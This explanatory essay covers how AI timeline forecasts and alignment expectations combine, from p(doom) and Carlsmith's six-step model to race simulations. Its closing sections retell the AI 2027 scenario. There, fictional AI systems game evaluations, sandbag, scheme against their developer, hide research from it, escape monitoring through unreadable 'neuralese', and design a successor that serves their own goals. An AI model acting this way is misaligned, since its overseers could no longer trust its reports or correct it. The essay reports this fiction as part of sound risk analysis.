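# How Expectations About AI Timelines and Alignment Progress Combine in Forecasts of AI's Future

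## The two beliefs and what they are beliefs about

AI forecasts predict when AI systems will be able to do the work of skilled people, especially AI researchers, and what will happen once they can. Most of them depend on a belief about when such AI will arrive and a belief about how far alignment will have progressed by then. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Evidence about timing comes mainly from measurements of what AI can do and how quickly it improves, while evidence about alignment comes from research on how training shapes what a system does, including in situations nobody has tested.

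People can agree about AI timelines without agreeing about alignment. By the spring of 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost everything) within five years and spoken of a "glorious future". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI more likely than not within the same few years. He was also the lead author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. In the ending its writers thought more likely, AI systems kill almost everyone. The two men's timelines do not explain why they expect such different outcomes.

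Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland broadly agree about the danger of AI but disagree about how long people have to do something about it. Both put their names to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which warns that humans will probably lose effective control of AI if companies keep racing towards systems smarter than people. But Lifland has consistently expected AGI later than Kokotajlo. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that the gap between their forecasts narrowed from decades in 2021 to a few years by January 2026.

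People discussing AI risk often combine both beliefs into one number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to the term, arguing that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make and that staff at AI companies used the phrase as if it did not. In an online discussion of the notes, one reader objected instead that the number leaves out the reasons behind it, and proposed replacing it with two dimensions, timelines and the tractability of alignment, each marked plus or minus. "Doom−−" would mean that little time remains and alignment is hard, and "doom+−" that there is plenty of time but alignment is hard. Another participant defended the single number, pointing out that people sensibly ask whether their side is winning a war even though the answer depends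 on what they do next. That is a fair reply to Nielsen, but it does not address the reader's objection.

People also count different things as doom. A narrower term is takeover risk, the probability that AI systems end up controlling the world against human wishes.

### Timelines and their milestones

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. A date without a probability is hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found this problem in Anthropic's forecast. Some of the company's statements ("we expect") suggested better than even odds, but it had not made clear what probability it meant.

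The stated level of ability causes more trouble, because people who talk about timelines can have different events in mind. Those listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time* include the development of a system with particular abilities, the moment AI takes over AI research, the first large effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. Even a careful record can mix them, as in the published history of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts, which draws on statements about human-machine parity, a "point of no return" and the automation of remote jobs. Small changes of wording also matter. In a 2023 survey, the median dates given by AI academics were decades apart depending on whether the question was about machines outperforming humans at every task or about the automation of every occupation.

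For this reason the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely dropped "AGI" as a milestone in favour of more precise ones. The four that matter most here, from least to most demanding, are these:

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the December 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Working alone, it gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
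| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | It qualifies as an AC, and its research judgement matches a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best, using 1% of computing power |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
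| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs at a level above the best human by twice the margin that separates the best human from the median professional |

The step from AC to SAR depends on what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing what to study, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with an AC can write and run experiments very quickly but may still need people to decide which ones are worth running.

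AC and SAR describe ability in AI development only, while TED-AI and superintelligence describe ability in nearly all lines of work. A SAR might therefore be poor at jobs far from AI research, although Mowshowitz expects a company that had one to use it to build broader systems quickly. The tests make two forecasts comparable, but they leave room for judgement because no one can actually put a future AI into a 2025 company and see what happens.

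Some forecasts use a different kind of milestone, transformative AI, which is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Because this milestone is defined by its effects, its date depends on how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

No benchmark measures these milestones directly. Forecasters often start from an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, because it is closer to what they want to predict.

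### Alignment: difficulty, pace and standard

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody can check its work. Developers of modern AI systems write down rules and goals, train a neural network to follow them, and watch how it behaves, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. According to the AI Futures Project, a company can then say that the system seems to be following the rules so far, but it cannot check whether the training worked. A system that has learned to be honest only about things its evaluators can verify might pass the same tests as one that is always honest.

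Someone who is pessimistic about alignment may mean that the problem is hard, that research on it is slow, or that a solution would have to be extremely good. The same person can be pessimistic about one of these and optimistic about another.

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science) to "impossible". The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tried to calibrate the scale by comparing amounts of labour. By its rough estimates, which AI models helped to produce, the rocketry that led up to and included Apollo took more than a hundred times as much work as steam-engine safety, while P versus NP has so far taken less than either. The upper part of the scale therefore measures whether the problem needs a new idea that money and extra staff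 cannot reliably buy, rather than how much work it takes. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* takes a more practical approach and ranks levels by the techniques that would be enough to align transformative AI. It also explains that difficulty matters for strategy because measures that are helpful or even necessary if alignment is easy can be dangerous if it is hard. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* develops the ten-level scale and treats alignment as harder to verify towards the hard end, among other changes.

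Pace is how quickly researchers get through the problem, whatever its size. It depends on how many people work on alignment and, increasingly, on how much of the work AI can do. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues for handing much of it to AI, because making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If that works, pace also depends on the AI timeline, because the AI that speeds up the rest of AI research could speed up alignment research too. But people would first need good reason to trust the AI doing the research.

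The standard is how good a solution has to be, and for which system. Aligning an AI well enough to help with alignment research is a lower standard than aligning a superintelligence directly. People also disagree about how much certainty is enough. The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that AI safety will resemble nuclear or air safety, where engineers add precautions and fix faults until the result is safe enough. Others think that a single failure with a superintelligence could be permanent, which leaves much less room to learn from mistakes. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, the developers have only a few months to test their methods, as Lifland explained in episode 50 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026). Their AI turns out to be aligned, but they were never sure that it would be. Whether they met the standard depends on whether it requires justified confidence in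 a good result or only the result itself.

An alignment timeline combines these beliefs into a probability distribution over the date when alignment methods will be good enough for the most capable AI then being built. What counts as good enough changes as AI advances, because methods that are adequate for this year's systems may fail on next year's. Someone can therefore think alignment is moderately difficult and still be pessimistic about the timing. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* places the problem's difficulty between that of steam-engine safety and Apollo, but still concludes that researchers are unlikely to finish in time.

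Solving alignment in time would not remove every danger. Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that the more basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including the power to create dangerous technologies. The AI Futures Project worries that aligned superintelligence could leave one person or a tiny group in effective control of the world.

### Takeoff and AI R&D speed-up

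Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years. Some forecasters measure it from the Automated Coder and others from the later Superhuman AI Researcher. Measuring from the Automated Coder adds the time AI takes to acquire research taste.

The reason to expect a takeoff is that AI can help to improve AI. The AI R&D speed-up is how many times faster AI progress goes because of that help. *AI 2027* calls it the progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which the scenario credits with about half of AI progress at the time, and not progress from adding computing power. Later forecasts sometimes use the speed-up for AI progress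 as a whole, so the same figure can describe different amounts of acceleration.

Faster progress is also easily confused with faster work by researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, stressed that accelerating overall progress by a given factor matters much more than making employees more productive by the same factor. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run, and they have limited computing power to run them on.

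A large speed-up need not last, either. In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, human researchers are halving the cost of training a certain kind of model every year when AI makes research a hundred times faster. The cost then begins to halve every 3.65 days. It might halve five to ten times before the researchers reached diminishing returns or physical limits, which humans would have reached without AI after five to ten years.

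Takeoff's starting date depends on when AI becomes able to automate the research. How long takeoff lasts depends on what happens afterwards, particularly whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than useful ideas become harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about how long it will last. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed most of this disagreement to Kokotajlo's higher estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

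A takeoff that starts early is not necessarily fast. The two tend to go together in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, but Kokotajlo was not sure they should. If takeoff began later, companies would have built up far more computing power by then, which could make it extremely fast.

A later takeoff gives alignment researchers more years to develop methods on weaker systems, while a longer one gives them more time to find out whether those methods still work on systems approaching superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to automate research in fifteen years and reach superintelligence a few months later therefore has reason to worry about having too little time for that testing, despite the long timeline.

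### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives probabilities, while a scenario describes one concrete path events could take. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, as Lifland acknowledged to Filan. AI 2027 had to give its fictional AI a particular set of goals, for example, even though its writers thought any particular set unlikely. Choosing the most probable event at every step would have made the story too calm, because major surprises are improbable in any given month but quite likely over several years.

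The think tank CFG built its scenarios differently, starting with a list of 25 factors that could shape the course of AI. Climate and energy researchers use a similar method when they want a set of contrasting futures. Such a set helps people prepare for a range of outcomes, while a single detailed story makes it easier to see where a chain of events might break.

A plan is a recommended path. AI 2040 is written as a scenario, but the AI Futures Project describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It does predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan. The story format was meant to expose difficulties that an abstract proposal can hide. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) called for more competing scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive.

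The years in the two titles therefore mean different things. In AI 2040, the year is when superintelligence arrives after governments have deliberately delayed it. In AI 2027, the year was the authors' mode, or most likely date, at the time of publication. Their medians, the dates with half the probability before them, were later. The median is usually later than the mode in timeline forecasts because the probability may peak within a few years, but some of it is spread over the following decades in case progress stalls.

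Several newspapers missed this distinction when they reported on the group's revised forecasts around the turn of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, they compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. This mismatch accounted for part of the delay they reported, and a real change in the group's views accounted for the rest.

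## A model of two competing dates

Someone with an AI timeline and an alignment timeline can combine them into the probability that alignment comes in time. For each year in which AI might arrive, they multiply the probability that it arrives then by the probability that alignment would be ready by then, and add up the results:

P(alignment in time) = Σₜ P(AI arrives in year t) × P(alignment is ready by t, given that AI arrives in t)

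"AI" here means whichever milestone makes a misaligned system dangerous, and "ready" means good enough for that system.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and that alignment has a 10%, 35% or 70% chance, respectively, of being ready by then. Someone who gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gets a 5% + 10.5% + 14% = 29.5% chance that alignment is ready when AI arrives. Someone who accepts the same readiness figures but gives the dates probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% gets 53.5%, which is 24 points higher. If the first person kept the same probabilities for the dates but put readiness at 80%, 90% and 95%, the result would be 86%.

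| Chance that alignment is ready by 2028 / 2032 / 2040 | Early arrival odds (50/30/20) | Late arrival odds (10/30/60) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 35% / 70% | 29.5% | 53.5% |
| 80% / 90% / 95% | 86% | 92% |
| 2% / 3% / 5% | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The arrival date makes a large difference only in the first row, where readiness rises steeply over the years when AI might arrive. An optimist who thinks alignment is nearly ready and a pessimist who thinks it is hopeless for decades both have little reason to care about a few years either way.

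Unlikely dates can matter a lot. Almost half of the 29.5% comes from the one-in-five chance that AI takes until 2040, and someone who looked only at the most likely year would estimate 10%. An unlikely early date can also matter. With the late odds, 2028 has a tenth of the probability but accounts for nearly a fifth of the cases in which alignment comes too late. Some writers on AI risk conclude that people should prepare for the year by which AI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median year.

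Before 2025, one contributor to an online forum did the same kind of calculation for the risk of catastrophe. The contributor put the risk at 65% if AGI came before 2025, falling in steps to 45% if it came after 2060. Weighting these figures by the contributor's own probabilities for when AGI would arrive gives an overall risk of about 50%. In these estimates, a delay of several decades lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points.

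The probability of catastrophe is not 100% minus the formula's result. A company could have a good alignment method and skip it because it is expensive, or deploy a system without one and avoid catastrophe by luck.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model of AI risk covers those later decisions in much more detail than dates. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true.

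| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and understands its strategic situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
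| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The model has a 2070 deadline, but it gives the third step, where alignment comes in, the same 40% probability whether the AI arrives in 2030 or 2069. Carlsmith does, however, remark that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Moving the deadline past 2070 raises the risk, as Carlsmith points out, because people have more time to build dangerous AI. A later arrival might instead lower the risk by giving researchers more time to prepare, but the fixed 40% does not account for that effect.

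Carlsmith warned against relying on the number. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they may treat the steps as less connected than they are, and multiplying many probabilities together tends to lower the result. Low and high guesses for the individual steps gave results between about 1% and 40%. Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic about alignment, objected to the structure itself, arguing that one could just as well start from catastrophe as the default and list everything that has to go right to prevent it.

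### Asking for an alignment date

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. They then tried to add the dates by which they expected someone to solve alignment, but found that very few had ever thought about it. The few who gave an answer ended at 2037. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, described the meeting and asked why people put so much more effort into forecasting AGI than into forecasting safe AGI.

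Apart estimated the chance that alignment will be solved before AGI arrives. It took 2037 as an optimistic median for solving alignment, with a standard deviation of ten years, and drew AGI dates from forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users. Alignment came first in about 59% of the draws. Apart then used this result to discount the average p(doom) from 24 published estimates, which was 29%. This probably counts some of the chance of solving alignment twice, since many of the people behind those estimates would already have allowed for it.

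Metaculus users have also answered the combined question directly. In *Will the control problem be solved*, the community forecast from 211 users was a 1% chance that it would be solved before "weak" AGI, a less demanding milestone than full AGI. Apart took its AGI dates from the same site, so most of the gap between 59% and 1% probably comes from the alignment estimates, for which Apart had only a handful of whiteboard guesses, though the two questions also set different standards for success. Metaculus users also gave 1% to a narrower question about superintelligence alignment, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, which has a deadline of 30 June 2027.

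### The race

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran an essay contest on AI worldviews in 2023. One entry, Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, dealt with uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model like Carlsmith's. A companion entry changed the model's structure to include timing. In Carlsmith's version, AI is like a single runner facing a row of hurdles, and the question is whether it finishes. The companion entry describes a race to end humanity in which AI has competitors, so the question becomes whether AI finishes first.

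The model compares when three outcomes would happen: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and alignment. The AI catastrophe requires all of Carlsmith's steps to occur, and each step takes time. The dates came from the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The simulation ran thousands of times, each time drawing new dates from the survey answers and recording which outcome came first. The author kept the probability of each step fixed at the survey average, so that any change in the result would come from the timing.

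The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and its median date for alignment was 2060. Adding the clock lowered the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. (The essay at one point calls this decrease of about 30% an "increase".) When the author fixed the year of AI's invention, moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay added roughly 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though the author doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support that figure.

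These dates are now outdated. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an earlier milestone than catastrophe, but the gap of more than 25 years is far too large for the difference in definitions to explain. The earlier date also weakens the essay's main result because, as the author noted, a clock makes much less difference when there is little time on it. Someone with short timelines should therefore expect a smaller discount than the fall from 9.8% to 6.7%.

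### What the medians hide

A forecast based only on the survey's medians would always put alignment three to six years after catastrophe. But individual answers were spread over many decades, and the two sets of dates overlapped. About 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe, as did 65% of those who thought alignment possible within a century.

As a simplified example, suppose the dates of catastrophe and alignment are independent and normally distributed, with medians of 2055 and 2060 and standard deviations of 15 years. Because the distributions overlap so much, alignment comes first about 41% of the time despite its later median. If the standard deviations were two years, it would come first about 4% of the time. Two people can therefore agree on both medians but disagree sharply about the chance of success because one of them is more confident about the dates.

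According to the essay, quite a lot of the fall in AI risk came from other disasters happening sooner. Each simulated world ends with whichever event comes first, so a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government in 2045 prevents an AI catastrophe that would otherwise have come in 2055. Judging whether humanity is safer therefore requires the total risk, or the probability that alignment is solved first, and not only the risk from AI.

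McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared these dangers more directly, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar hazards together add only about 0.003% of existential risk a year. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research takes about 1 percentage point off the risk from superintelligence, so on those figures waiting is clearly worthwhile. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are a much bigger concern, with a combined risk this century of around 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive those technologies, which is McAleese's main argument for wanting it sooner.

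### One moment or many years

The race model treats alignment as a single event that reduces the risk of out-of-control AI to zero. Its author later thought this was too strict, since people might settle for a known, tolerable risk. The author also tried a version in which developers could win by finding a reliable test for misalignment before they exposed a system to dangerous situations. That version moved much more probability from catastrophe to alignment, so the definition of success may matter as much as the dates.

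McAleese's estimate is gradual. It starts with a 50% risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 and falls by about one percentage point a year, reaching zero after 50 years. For the three dates in the worked example, the risk would be 44%, 40% and 32%. The average risk is then about 40% with the early arrival odds and about 36% with the late odds. Switching between these odds changes the average risk by fewer than five points, compared with 24 points in the first row of the table. McAleese's rate of progress and the straight line are both guesses, but the comparison shows that much of the large effect in the worked example comes from its steep readiness figures.

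In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also lets risk fall gradually, but at a changing speed. He expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists and a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study. Progress is then very rapid for some weeks or months, stays fast for perhaps a year, and slows as the easier problems run out. Bostrom works out when launching AGI would be best for people alive today, given that some of them would die of ordinary causes during the wait. Waiting is least useful when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

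All these models use time as a proxy for the work done in it. The race model's author admitted that money or expertise might be the real constraint. McAleese listed reasons one year of research might be worth more than another: the number of researchers changes, they solve the easier problems first, and experiments become more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble superintelligence.

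The economist Li Gan separates time from its effects. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the danger at any moment during takeoff as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability gain] × e^(−S)

Here F is the AI's capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The h term is the danger from a system that capable existing, which builds up for as long as it exists. The k term is the danger of moving to a stronger system. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year of research leaves about 36% of it.

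That 8.3% comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and nobody has measured the real figure. If safety research achieved nothing, S would stay at zero and a delay would only expose people to existing systems for longer. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formalizes this trade-off. Slowing down helps only if the extra safety knowledge outweighs the extra months of exposure. More effort can only partly replace time. In the scenario, giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

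### When the two dates move together

Apart's calculation drew the AGI date and the alignment date separately, as if knowing one gave no information about the other. A reader pointed out that the two dates were very unlikely to be independent, and Apart agreed that the calculation was only an illustration. The formula at the start of this section allows for a connection, because it uses the probability that alignment is ready *given* that AI arrives in a particular year. Anyone who takes that probability from a separate alignment forecast implicitly assumes that the dates are independent.

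A simulation that draws the two dates independently from pooled survey answers can also pair one respondent's early date for catastrophe with another's early date for alignment, producing a future that neither respondent believes in.

In the simplified model, the median date is around 2055 for catastrophe and around 2060 for alignment. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 41% of the time. This falls to 30% with a correlation of 0.8, meaning that early dates for one strongly tend to go with early dates for the other, and to 15% with a correlation of 0.95. Because correlated dates tend to shift earlier or later together, the one with the later median is less likely to come first. If alignment had the earlier median, the same correlation would raise its chance of coming first.

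Positive correlation also makes the arrival date less informative about whether alignment will be ready. In the independent version, alignment has a 9% chance of being ready if catastrophe is due in 2040 and a 75% chance if it is due in 2070. With a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 19% and 41%. They are closer together because whatever speeds up or delays AI probably does the same to alignment. A negative correlation would move them further apart.

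The two dates may move together, because general advances in computing and research methods would help both kinds of work, and AI may itself speed up alignment research. Bostrom's safety windfall is an extreme case, since much of the progress starts only when AGI exists. If that is right, alignment could arrive shortly after AGI in almost any year, and whether it came in time would depend mainly on whether developers waited before deploying the system. But a commercial race could push the dates in opposite directions by bringing AI forward while drawing people and computing power away from safety.

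Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks takeover risk is probably lower if automation comes later. By then, more people would be working on preventing takeover, and they would know more. Takeoff would probably be slower too. If each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, full automation arrives later and progress after it is slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to use weaker, trusted systems to supervise stronger ones.

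Forethought's main counterargument is that today's way of building AI may be unusually safe. Current models pick up a detailed understanding of human values from human writing, which could make it fairly easy to train them to act on those values. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. If superintelligence arrives soon, it is more likely to come from today's methods, so alignment could be closer to ready for an arrival in 2028 than for one in 2035 by some other route.

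## How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* uses a story to express the two beliefs that the models in the previous section expressed as numbers. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027 and discovers that its most capable system is working against it. The story's two endings differ far more in how alignment goes than in when superintelligence arrives.

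In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covering the years 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting several developments more than a year before ChatGPT came out, including models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. The group also acknowledges that the scenario got many things wrong. The successes it lists concern the period before AI takes over AI research, so they support the early chapters of *AI 2027* better than the later ones.

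### Drafts, exercises and forecasts

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them in mid-2024, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They published it on 3 April 2025.

The writers described the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. The AI Futures Project says they did this many times, without aiming for any particular ending. Working forwards keeps each event consistent with earlier ones, but an early mistake affects everything after it. Starting again gave the writers a chance to correct such mistakes after seeing their effects.

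About 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-playing war game, also shaped the story. (The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says more than 30.) In each one, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out what happens after April 2027, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen the AI. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may consider extreme measures. Most runs ended with superintelligence, but the AI followed human intentions in some and not in others. Such exercises can suggest how governments and companies might react, but they can't show whether a training method works, because someone has to decide that for the game.

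More than 100 people commented on drafts. The group thanks, among others, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of ambitious claims about AI. The group also offered readers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast.

Five research supplements accompanied the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AI systems might develop, and security. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described a connection between the supplements and the story that varied from one supplement to the next and was looser than calculating the dates first and then writing a story to fit them.

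The compute forecast came closest to that picture. Much of the work on it happened early, and the writers copied its numbers into the story, where they were easy to adjust. The writers did not know what goals the AI would have, so they listed the possibilities and gave the fictional AI the goals they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explained the writers' reasoning.

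The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was 2027 when drafting began. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had done relatively little training on such tasks. By the time of publication, his median had moved later. But the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

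One reason to build a story around the mode is that it is the most likely year, whereas the median may fall in a year that isn't especially likely. But a story set in the modal year moves faster than the writers expected, since their medians were later.

### How the story reaches a choice

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. The speed-ups in the story apply only to algorithms, so when Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress ten times faster, overall AI progress is about five times faster.

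| System | Date in the story | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | State of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Usually follows its rules, but often flatters researchers |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned, with some flattery |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned but not hostile; honest only where training can check |
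| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Works against the company |

OpenBrain's alignment work becomes more elaborate with each system. The company trains Agent-1 to follow a document of goals and rules, then looks for cases where the model departs from them. Its safety team later finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped onto the internet, though the test does not show whether it would try to. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 to the public but continues to use it for AI research.

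OpenBrain adopts a plan for Agent-3 that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out at OpenAI in 2023. The plan was to align a model good enough to speed up alignment research, check that it was aligned, and then use it to align its successor. In the story, the alignment step only partly succeeds. Agent-3 tries to make its results look good to the company rather than be good, though it is not plotting against anyone. The check is inconclusive, because Agent-3's behaviour is consistent both with having absorbed the rules properly and with biding its time. OpenBrain starts using it to align the next system anyway.

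The checks resemble methods that researchers were already using or proposing in 2025. The safety team erases Agent-3's memory and asks the same question in a different way, to see whether the answers agree. It stages "honeypots", situations in which the model seems able to misbehave without being caught, for example by telling it that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. It also builds "model organisms", models that it misaligns on purpose to study them, and finds that its methods cannot correct the worst cases. But Agent-3 is smart enough to guess that some situations might be tests, and people need several days to check its behaviour in a single situation.

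According to the AI Futures Project, the problem comes from what the training rewards. Early training succeeds in giving Agent-3 the character of a helpful and honest assistant. Later training mostly rewards success at long, difficult tasks. Only a small part of it rewards honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that part also rewards answers that merely seem honest. The model's understanding of honesty gradually changes to permit whatever earns high scores. It also picks up habits such as acquiring information and influence, at first to be a better assistant but, after enough training, for their own sake. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of this training.

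The story also assumes that people lose the ability to read what the AI is thinking. In March 2027 OpenBrain stops relying on written reasoning and lets its models pass long lists of numbers back to themselves, which the scenario calls "neuralese". These lists could hold more than 1,000 times as much information as words, but people cannot easily interpret them. The writers were unsure about this forecast. They wrote that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of the scenario's pessimism about alignment therefore depends on a prediction about how companies will design their models.

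OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but not conclusive. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks but not at most other tasks. Noise usually makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was holding back on purpose. Probes, detectors trained on a model's internal activity, indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The model organisms show that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or remove such scheming if it existed. But the probes are known for false alarms, and some staff believe that monitoring would prevent a misaligned Agent-4 from doing much harm.

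The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint committee to oversee the company, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The writers thought it very plausible that a company would never catch scheming like Agent-4's. If nobody caught it, there would be no memo and no vote, and events would presumably continue much as they do in the worse ending. Both endings therefore assume some luck, because the company catches the scheming in both.

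### Two endings from one timeline

AI 2027's two endings are the same up to the committee's vote. The vote is 6–4 in both, but with opposite results, so only two members would have to change sides to lead to the other ending.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down and reassess |
| Response to the warning signs | Quick fixes that make them go away | Isolate the copies of Agent-4, question them and shut the system down |
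| Alignment researchers with access | About ten | Several dozen more at once, and hundreds more by January 2028 |
| Next systems | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to serve its own interests | Safer-1 to Safer-4, starting with a weaker model that reasons in English |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Its goals | To make the world safe for Agent-4 | The ones its developers intended, though they cannot be sure |
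| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People survive, with a small committee in control of the AI at first |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by four months, from about two months after the vote in the race ending to about six months after the vote in the slowdown ending.

OpenBrain begins the slowdown by cutting off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. The copies now have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies. Researchers also take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one separately about its research. The versions cannot agree on a story, so they contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inner workings of neural networks and has been hiding this, and shuts it down.

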